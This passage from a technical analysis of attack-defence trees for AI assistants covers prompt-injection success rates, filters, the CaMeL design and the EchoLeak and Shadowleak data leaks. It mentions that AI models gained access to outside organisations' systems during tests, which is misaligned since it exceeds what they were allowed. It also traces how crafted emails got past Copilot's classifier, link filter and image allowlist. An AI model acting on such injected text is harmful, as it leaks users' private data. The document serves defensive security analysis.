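| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Choosing a different model can therefore matter more than any filter in the previous table. The setting matters almost as much, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed against most in another. The two coding rows may reflect different tests rather than a decline from Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Like the models in the agent contest, GPT-5.6 was more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

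The best result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If the true rate were 2.3% per scenario, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing no successes. The attacks may also be too weak to test current models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

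### Repeated attempts

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the calculation used for the password game gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

Countermeasures are also less effective against repeated attempts. Opus 4.8's safeguards cut the success rate of a single coding attack from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of 70%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99.9% without the safeguards and 88% with them, a reduction of only 12%. If this countermeasure has a single value in an attack-defence tree, the tree must also include the number of attempts that value covers.

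Actual attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

One likely reason is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If each attempt succeeds 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is still 4.7% for one attempt, but it rises to 31% after ten and 50% after 100, which is closer to the measured pattern. Another likely reason is that many attempts repeat the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks may contain one attack repeated many times. Training on more of these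 attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The lower curve can understate the risk, because an attacker can often choose the scenario. In the invented example, an attacker who knows which half is weak succeeds almost every time within 100 attempts. An analyst should therefore split a step such as "inject the assistant" by setting, with one leaf for coding and another for the graphical interface, under an OR node that takes the value of the worst case.

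### Layers that fail together

The calculation for RAND's layers around model weights assumed that the layers fail independently. On that assumption, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$. If an adaptive attacker passes each layer 90% of the time, the same three layers let through $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$.

The danger for a tree is that a test of each layer separately may barely register the second kind of attacker. Suppose one attacker in 100 is adaptive and passes each layer 90% of the time, while the other 99 pass each layer 10% of the time. Each layer then misses 10.8% of all attacks, and multiplying gives $0.108^3 \approx 0.13\%$. The true figure is

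$$0.01\times 0.729 + 0.99\times 0.001 \approx 0.83\%$$

which is more than six times as high. Within each group, the layers fail independently, but across the whole population they fail together because the same person beats all three. Nearly nine-tenths of the successful attacks come from that one attacker in 100.

Filters are especially likely to share weaknesses, since they all look for text that reads like an instruction. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when several detectors were stacked. Companies do stack defences, and according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened prompts and spotlighting with a product called Prompt Shields. Two layers give more protection when they depend on different things, such as a filter and a limit on the assistant's permissions, because text that gets past the filter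 by sounding like ordinary data doesn't give the assistant a permission it lacks.

### What an imperfect filter is still worth

A filter with a 90% failure rate under expert attack can still be useful, because most attackers are not experts with 800 attempts. Someone who plants the same text on thousands of web pages is running a fixed attack, and a filter may stop nearly all of it. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

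Filters also force skilled attackers to make more attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, excluding targets where the attacker never succeeded. Opus 4.8's safeguards raise the average number of independent attempts needed from about 14 to 48. The increase is trivial if an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but it may be enough to send the attacker elsewhere if each attempt requires getting a new document into a company's files.

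The strongest reason to pay for this delay is that failed attempts can give the attacker away, as they did in the password game. Suppose each failure has a probability $d$ of triggering an alert that ends the attack. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $d = 5\%$ (an invented figure), this probability is 60% at Opus 4.8's unprotected rate of 7.03% and 30% at the protected rate of 2.09%. With no detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds at either rate. The safeguards halve the risk only if someone watches for failed attacks, so the portfolio has to include both safeguards and monitoring.

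Two things weaken the case for a filter. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model and filter, where failures alert nobody. Unskilled attackers can also copy a text that an expert has already adapted to the filter and published. A defender who buys a filter for its effect on unskilled attackers should expect to keep updating it, and the filter harms legitimate users from the first day.

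Anthropic tested its browser agent, running Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards had become almost useless on this model. The new ones cut the success rate by more than four-fifths, though these figures will also become outdated.

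### Removing the path

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data apart, in four steps that Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the emails, web pages and files. It can return a value, such as a date or an address, but cannot add steps to the plan.
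3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels and can refuse.

In the email tree, if the owner asks for a summary of today's messages, the plan has no sending step, so a planted email can't make the assistant send anything, however the attacker words it. If the owner asks the assistant to reply to an address contained in a message, the plan does include sending, and protection depends on the policy check.

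*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) divides 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, into 97 in which the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use and 47 in which the plan could serve the attacker. It also reports reruns of CaMeL on these tasks with the policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) cover AgentDojo more broadly.

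| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, full AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *AgentSys*, AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30% |
| Banking with GPT-5.2, checks on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking with GPT-5.2, checks off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Banking with MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking with MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |

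The later tests suggest that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks than its published rate of 67%. The banking rows show that most of this loss comes from the policy checks, which roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Planning before reading untrusted data already stopped about 99% of the attacks or more, and the checks stopped the rest. But these are the benchmark's own attacks. Leaving the checks off would be riskier against an adaptive attacker, who would concentrate on requests like the 47, where the checks are the main obstacle.

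There is less evidence from adaptive attacks on CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues left it out because planted text cannot influence the plan in most of their chosen scenarios, so their attacks were bound to fail. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

Several ways past the design remain:

- **Data that is itself the instruction.** If the user asks the assistant to pay whatever a file says, an attacker who can change the file can redirect the payment. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.
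- **The first request.** The privileged model trusts the user's message, so an attacker who persuades the user to paste in a harmful request gets it into the plan.
- **Misleading answers.** A summary can repeat an attacker's text to the user, who may act on it.
- **Side channels.** A program that contacts a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to whoever counts the visits.
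- **Mistakes in the software.** *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

Tallam and Miller also point to the work of writing a policy for every tool. A company with hundreds of tools could easily get some of those policies wrong.

It may be possible to recover the lost usefulness. Randori, the agent presented in *The LLMbda Calculus*, can permit specific uses of untrusted data in its plan before it has read any. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times by changing a file that the user had told the agent to obey. The test covers only banking, and the same researchers built and tested the agent.

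Users can also make attacks less likely to succeed by asking for something specific. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17% of the time when the request named the action and its details, and 54% of the time when the action depended on outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

### Rankings with ranges

An attack success rate is uncertain when it comes from a limited number of tests. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports 576 runs per defence on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of runs against one design (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.5%) and in 1.9% against prompt hardening (1.1% to 3.4%). The design with the lower rate is probably safer, but the intervals overlap, and more runs would narrow them. Prompt hardening left the agent more useful, completing 88% of ordinary tasks compared with 80% under the other design.

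Repeating the same attacks, however many times, would not reduce the second kind of uncertainty, which is about the attacker. Results for two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI, show how much this matters. *AutoDojo* tested each filter with a fixed attack and with an adaptive one. The adaptive attack had only six rounds of revision, and its only feedback was whether each attempt had worked. The last two rows use the stronger search from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

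| Attacker and model | PIGuard | Protect AI | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 7.2% | PIGuard |
| Six rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 15.4% | Protect AI |
| Up to 800 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 90% | PIGuard |
| Up to 800 attempts, GPT-5 Mini | 49% | 81% | PIGuard |

The order reverses between the first two rows, which use the same model, and then reverses back. The second reversal is less certain because the models and tasks also changed.

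A defender who expects only the first two kinds of attacker can choose by estimating the share $s$ who adapt. PIGuard lets through $28.0s$ percent of attacks and Protect AI lets through $7.2(1-s)+15.4s$ percent, so PIGuard is better when $s$ is below about 36% and Protect AI is better above that. A defender with no idea of the share could compare the worst mistakes. Protect AI lets through 7.2 percentage points more attacks than PIGuard if nobody adapts, while PIGuard lets through 12.6 points more than Protect AI if everybody does, so Protect AI is the more cautious choice.

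Other branches of the tree can settle the choice between the filters or make it irrelevant. Suppose the assistant is in the password game's tree, beside the stolen account that succeeds 20% of the time. Against the fixed attack, both filters leave the root at 20%, so PIGuard's perfect score gives it no advantage. Against six rounds of revision, the root is 28% with PIGuard and 20% with Protect AI. Protect AI therefore does at least as well at the root against both attackers, and the defender can choose it without estimating $s$.

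Neither filter keeps the assistant branch below 49% against the strongest search. Removing the assistant's permission to send would hold the root at 20% against all of these attackers, because that protection doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email. The uncertain number is then how much usefulness is lost, which the developer can measure on its own users' requests before paying for anything.

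## An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot: choosing countermeasures when some attack paths are unknown

Removing an assistant's permission to send messages protects the data only if messages are the only way to get the data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer questions, could not send emails by itself. But in January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one crafted email could make Copilot disclose private data to an outsider, without the recipient clicking on anything. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

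### From discovery to disclosure

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft the same month. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes in each affected application. It had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding more flaws in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on Aim Security's account, reports that Microsoft corrected the service on its own servers in May. The advisory and the research followed on 11 June.

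Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale used for the hospital assistant, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected systems beyond Copilot and slightly compromised data integrity. Both gave it the maximum exploitability score of 3.9.

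That score is a reason to doubt Nagaraja and Bahsi's assumption that guardrails raise attack complexity from low to high. Copilot had several guardrails, but once someone had found a way past them, both scorers rated the complexity as low.

As far as anyone has reported, the attack harmed no customers. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected, but adds that Copilot's default settings had very likely left organisations at risk. The evidence comes mainly from Microsoft, and customers would have had trouble checking it because, as Reddy and Gujral note, a victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

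### How the protections failed together

A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the program that displayed the answers could load images only from approved sites. As a tree, the attack looks like this:

- Private data reaches an outsider (ordered AND)
  - an outsider's email enters the material that Copilot reads
  - Copilot follows instructions in the email; blocked by the classifier
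  - Copilot's answer includes a web address that contains private data; blocked by the link filter
  - a request goes to that address (OR)
    - the user clicks on it
    - the display program loads it as an image; blocked by the list of approved sites

The researchers got past each protection in turn. They worded the email as a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier didn't flag it. They then used a way of writing links that the filter didn't recognise. The attack now needed only one click. Loading the address as an image removed the need for the click, and a Microsoft service on the approved list passed the request on to the outside site.

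An analyst who drew these protections as closed inhibition gates would have given the attack an infinite cost. Giving each protection a small chance of failure and multiplying those chances together would also have been too optimistic, because an attacker may be able to work on one protection at a time. If one variation of the attack in 100 gets past each protection, an attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can see which protection stopped each attempt, perhaps by practising on their own Copilot subscription, needs about 300, or 100 for each protection.

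All three protections also relied on recognising the wording of an email, the notation of a link or the name of a site. Aim Security mentions a different kind of countermeasure, setting Copilot to ignore external emails. This blocks the step that every version of the attack needs, whatever link notation or approved site the attacker uses. But Copilot then can't summarise an email from a customer, so many companies would probably leave the setting off.

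### What a careful tree could have listed

Most of the EchoLeak attack was public knowledge before Aim Security found it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The main difference from EchoLeak is that the user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

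| Part of EchoLeak | Known by the end of 2024? |
|---|---|
| Instructions arrive in outside text | yes, on web pages in 2023 and by email to Copilot in 2024 |
| Copilot looks up private data for the attacker | yes, in the 2024 flaw |
| The data leaves in a link | yes, in the 2024 flaw |
| The data leaves in an image request | yes, as a risk in other applications |
| An approved service passes on the request | as a general type of web flaw |
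| The link filter misses one notation | as a general weakness of filters |

A careful analyst could therefore have included the whole path in the tree, at least in general terms. It would have been much harder to predict that the last two steps would work on Copilot. But wrongly marking a path as blocked has the same effect on the calculation as leaving it out.

Deciding how general to make each attack step is difficult. "Get the answer to trigger an outgoing request" covers EchoLeak and many attacks that nobody has found yet, but an analyst can hardly estimate its cost. The cost of a narrower step, such as "Use this service to load an image", is easier to estimate, but that step leaves out attacks that use any other service.

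The general version would also have covered Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool reported in June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email could make the tool find private data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. The service made the request, not the user's browser, so a list of approved sites in the browser would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

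New Copilot flaws keep appearing, including the one described in Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Trees can also omit some actors entirely. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had themselves gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests.

### What an unlisted path does to the front

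An unlisted path is a way of reaching the attacker's goal that the tree does not contain. Let $c(P)$ be the cost of the cheapest attack in the tree against portfolio $P$, and $u$ the cost of the cheapest unlisted path. The attacker's true cost is the smaller of the two:

$$c_{\text{true}}(P)=\min\big(c(P),\,u\big)$$

The two-branch example had the front (0, 5), (4, 10), (12, ∞). If an unlisted path costs the attacker 8, the true pairs are (0, 5), (4, 8) and (12, 8). The last is dominated because spending 12 protects no better than spending 4, so the front is (0, 5), (4, 8).

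| Cheapest unlisted path | True front | Extra attack cost from spending 12 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 8 | (0, 5), (4, 8) | 0 |
| 11 | (0, 5), (4, 10), (12, 11) | 1 |
| 30 | (0, 5), (4, 10), (12, 30) | 20 |

Unlisted paths therefore do the most harm to the case for the most expensive portfolios.

The number of omitted paths also matters. If each has an independent 10% chance of costing 8 or less, omitting one probably doesn't change the result. With ten omissions, the chance that at least one costs 8 or less is $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$.

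The formula assumes that no countermeasure affects the unlisted path. If the countermeasure that costs 4 also blocks that path, the original front was right. Countermeasures at shared steps, such as the cap on outgoing data for model weights, are worth more than the tree shows because they can also block unlisted paths.

### Catalogues and reviewers

Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak with entries in standard lists of software weaknesses and security controls, some of them published in 2021 and 2023. This matching suggests that working through a catalogue at each node would have prompted the right questions, although the right entries are easier to find after an attack than before it.

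Catalogues mostly list individual techniques, whereas EchoLeak combined several. A tree is good at representing combinations. If an attack has five stages and the analyst lists ten techniques for each, the tree has 50 attack steps but represents $10^5 = 100{,}000$ paths, so nobody has to think of each path separately. But if the analyst leaves out an eleventh technique at one stage, the tree omits 10,000 paths.

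People can miss threats even when they use a checklist. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reviews a study of STRIDE, a widely used method that prompts analysts with six types of threat. Participants found threats that were largely correct but missed many others. Studies of LINDDUN, a method for privacy threats that comes with a catalogue of threat trees, had the same result.

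Schneier advises revising a tree over time and showing it to colleagues. If two people list attacks separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose one lists 20 attacks, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's attacks. If that person's 15 attacks are also about half of all the attacks, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 between them, so about five are missing.

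The estimate assumes that the two people's omissions are independent. Two engineers with the same training are likely to think of the same attacks and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate of missing attacks too low. A reviewer with different experience would be better. For example, a web-security specialist could review a tree drawn by a language-model specialist, since EchoLeak required knowledge of both fields.

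### How well people build trees

Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested 102 students, 53 with a strong computer science background and 49 with a limited one. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture on attack-defence trees. In one task, the students converted a written description of an attack into a tree. Of the 89 trees, 57 matched the original tree on seven measures, such as the numbers of attack nodes, countermeasures and AND nodes, and most of the others were close. However, two trees can match on these measures and still differ in content.

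The students also drew trees for scenarios they chose themselves. The researchers rated 58 of the 87 trees as largely complete and five as largely incomplete. Technical background made little difference to either task.

These results support letting managers and other non-specialists take part in drawing trees. They are weaker evidence about unlisted paths, because neither task shows how many attacks on a real product the students would have missed. In the first task, all the attacks were in the text. In the second, the students could choose scenarios they understood, and a rater compared each tree with what seemed relevant to that scenario.

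Some comprehension scores are also less encouraging than the overall conclusion. Students with a limited background answered 34% of the questions about attack vectors correctly, and computer science students answered 45%. The figures for questions about levels of abstraction were 26% and 37%. A manager who can follow a tree may therefore still struggle to identify the attacks it contains.

Giving people an existing tree to work on may help. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) found that users did better on practical tasks, such as reading and extending an existing tree. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), Schiele and Gadyatskaya compare attack-defence trees with two other types of diagram, attack graphs and CORAS, for people with little technical background.

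### Trees drafted by software

Drawing an attack tree by hand is slow for a large organisation, and *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main reason to automate the work. Among recent systems, *SynAT* (2026) builds trees from online discussions about security, and practitioners accepted 84% of its trees in a practical trial. *ThreatForest* instead reads a program's source code, and it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application across seven sample applications.

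Such a system can list more steps in an afternoon than most teams would write down. Language models rated *ThreatForest*'s trees between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But acceptance and quality scores measure only what is in a tree, so a tree with ten excellent steps and a missing branch could score higher than a complete tree with some clumsy steps.

The source material also limits what the software can find. A system that learns from discussions will have difficulty including an attack that nobody has discussed. One that reads only Copilot's code might find the list of approved sites but miss that a service belonging to another Microsoft product would forward requests. However, one of *ThreatForest*'s expert reviews checks for missing threats.

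A fairer test of completeness would give the software a description of a system from before a known attack and check whether the attack appears in the tree. If the software uses a language model, the attack would have to be newer than the model's training data, because a model trained on reports of EchoLeak can list it without being able to discover new attacks.

### Estimating how much is missing

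Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies a method from ecology to automated software testing. A biologist who collects insects in a forest finds some species many times and others only once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others the biologist hasn't found. In software testing, program behaviours take the place of species.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

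$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of attack seen exactly once. Suppose a company has 200 reports of attacks on its assistant, and 18 kinds of attack appear in only one report each. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind of attack is 18 ÷ 200 = 9%.

We can see why this works by picking one of the 200 reports at random and treating it as the latest. Its kind of attack would have been new if no other report described it, which is true of 18 of the 200.

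The estimate is rough with so few reports. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is less than $1/n$, so with 200 reports the typical error could be up to 7 percentage points.

The 9% is also a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of attack are missing from the tree. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) estimates the number of undiscovered kinds separately, as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the company has seen six kinds twice, the estimate is 18² ÷ 12 = 27 kinds. The tree could therefore lack 27 kinds of attack even though only about one report in 11 would reveal a new one.

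### Why attackers who seek novelty break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each kind of attack stays roughly the same during sampling. But an attacker who knows that the company has blocked the familiar attacks has a strong reason to look for an unfamiliar one. If half of all attackers deliberately use something new and the other half behave as before, the chance that the next attack is new is about 55%, rather than the estimated 9%.

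Even without an opponent, a change in the search can make predictions wrong. In one of Böhme's tests, a program that adapts its inputs as it learns had run 70.5% of another program's statements after ten minutes. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the real figure was 83.3%. Most of the longer-range predictions were accurate because discovery slowed over time, but a company can't count on attackers slowing down in the same way.

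Repeated attacks also distort the estimate. If someone sends 10,000 copies of an attack the company already knows, the estimate falls from 9% to 18 ÷ 10,200, or about 0.2%, although the company has learned nothing about unknown attacks. A reward scheme that pays only for new kinds of attack biases the estimate upward, because researchers have little reason to report a kind that someone else has already found.

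The analyst also has to decide what counts as a new kind. EchoLeak is new if the analyst defines kinds by the link notation and the approved service, but not if the kind is "an email makes Copilot put private data in a web address". Broad categories give a lower estimate than narrow ones from the same reports.

The estimate is still useful as a warning, because if 9% of reports keep describing new kinds of attack, the tree is clearly unfinished. A low figure is much less informative. The front depends on $u$, the cost of the unlisted path, which the estimate doesn't measure whether it is high or low.

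### Keeping money for detection and recovery

A defender can keep part of the budget for measures that don't depend on how the attacker got in. Take the two-branch example again, with a budget of 12 and a loss of 40 if an attack succeeds. The defender can buy both countermeasures for 12. Alternatively, the defender can buy only the cheaper one for 4 and spend the other 8 on detection and recovery, which halves the loss from any attack. (The loss and the effect of detection are invented.)

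Against an attacker who can spend 11, both countermeasures together prevent any loss unless an unlisted path costs 11 or less, in which case the loss is 40. With detection, the loss is 20 in either case, because the attacker can still afford the listed attack that costs 10. Detection is better if the chance of such an unlisted path is above 50%.

If the attacker can spend only 9, the cheaper countermeasure stops every listed attack. An unlisted path within that budget would then cost the defender 20 with detection and 40 without it. Detection is at least as good here no matter how likely the unlisted path is.

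Detection can also miss attacks. Shadowleak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in anything the customer monitored. Recovery does little for leaked data, because the company can't reliably retrieve it from whoever has it. It works better against an attacker who alters or deletes records, if the company has good backups.

### Limiting the damage

For leaks, reducing what an attacker can get is often more useful than recovery. Aim Security says that EchoLeak could expose any material Copilot was using, including the chat history and documents it had fetched. Copilot could read whatever the user could read. If a company lets the assistant search only the current project's files, any attack through the assistant, however it works, is limited to those files. Reddy and Gujral recommend giving assistants the least access they need.

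This makes the assistant less useful, since employees often want it to find things they have forgotten. It also doesn't protect against an attack that bypasses the assistant, such as one using a stolen account.

### Choosing across several trees

The defender can draw several trees instead of relying on one, and look for a portfolio of countermeasures that does reasonably well in all of them. Suppose both branches of the example go through the assistant, and an attacker with a budget of 11 does as much damage as possible. Limiting what the assistant can read costs 6 and reduces the loss from 40 to 10 for any attack through the assistant.

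The table gives the defender's spending plus loss for the tree as drawn and for two variants, each with one added path that costs 8. The added path goes through the assistant in one variant and around it in the other.

| Purchase | Tree as drawn | Path through the assistant | Path around the assistant | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Both countermeasures | 12 | 52 | 52 | 36 |
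| Limit on access | 16 | 16 | 46 | 6 |
| All three | 18 | 28 | 58 | 18 |

Regret is the difference between a purchase's total and the best total in the same column. For example, if the tree as drawn is correct, buying nothing has a total of 40 and the best total is 12, so the regret is 28. The minimax regret rule picks the purchase whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the limit on access.

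A defender who looked only at the worst total in each row would buy nothing, because no purchase stops an attack that goes around the assistant, and buying nothing at least avoids the price. Worst-case reasoning about unlisted paths generally has this problem, since a defender can always imagine an attack that avoids everything they might buy. Comparing regret works better because, for an attack that nothing can stop, each purchase's regret is only the money wasted on it.

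However, minimax regret ignores how likely each tree is, so one far-fetched tree can determine the result. Adding or removing an option can also change the ranking of the others. The defender still chooses which trees to compare, so the same omissions remain possible.

### How cheap the unlisted path has to be

Working backwards from the decision is often easier than estimating $u$. Against an attacker who can spend 11, an unlisted path changes the choice only if it costs 11 or less. The defender can test for such a path by hiring outside specialists, giving them a budget of 11 and asking them to get data out by any means. If they succeed, the more expensive portfolio was a mistake. If they fail, that is some evidence in its favour, though another team might have succeeded.

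The same approach gives a threshold for the probability $q$ of an affordable unlisted path through the assistant, ignoring paths that bypass it. Buying both countermeasures costs $12 + 40q$ on average, while the limit on access costs 16, so buying both is cheaper only if $q$ is below 10%. The defender should therefore choose both over the limit only if more than 90% confident that no such path exists. Few companies with an assistant like Copilot could claim that confidence after EchoLeak.

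The 9% from the Good–Turing example is the chance that the next report is of a new kind, so it should not be used as $q$, the chance that a cheap enough path exists at all. With an estimated 27 undiscovered kinds of attack, $q$ could be far higher.

### What an incomplete tree can still establish

An unlisted path can lower the attacker's true cost but never raise it. If a tree correctly shows an open attack that costs 5, the attacker can carry it out for 5 whatever else the analyst has missed. The tree can therefore overstate how well the system is protected, but any gap it correctly shows is real. The missing precondition in the hospital's tree made the best portfolios look more effective than they were, but it did not make any of the listed preconditions less dangerous.

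An incomplete tree can also show that spending is wasted. In the email tree, the login key cost 6 and left the cheapest attack at 5. If there is an unlisted path with cost $u$, the cheapest attack costs $\min(5, u)$ with or without the key, so the key alone still adds nothing. More generally, if one portfolio raises the cost of the cheapest listed attack more than another does, an unlisted path whose cost neither portfolio changes can make the two equal but can't reverse their order.

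The ranking of two portfolios can reverse if only one of them blocks the unlisted path. Suppose portfolio X raises the cost of the cheapest listed attack to 20, and Y raises it to 15. If an unlisted path costs 8 and only Y blocks it, the attacker's true minimum cost is 8 under X and 15 under Y. A defender choosing between portfolios with similar scores should therefore prefer the one whose countermeasures apply to the most paths, including paths nobody has described.

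At the end of 2024, an analyst could have drawn a tree for Copilot using only the public attacks, without knowing about the unusual link notation or the service that passed on requests. The tree would still have shown that, by default, outsiders could feed text to an assistant that could read everything its user could.
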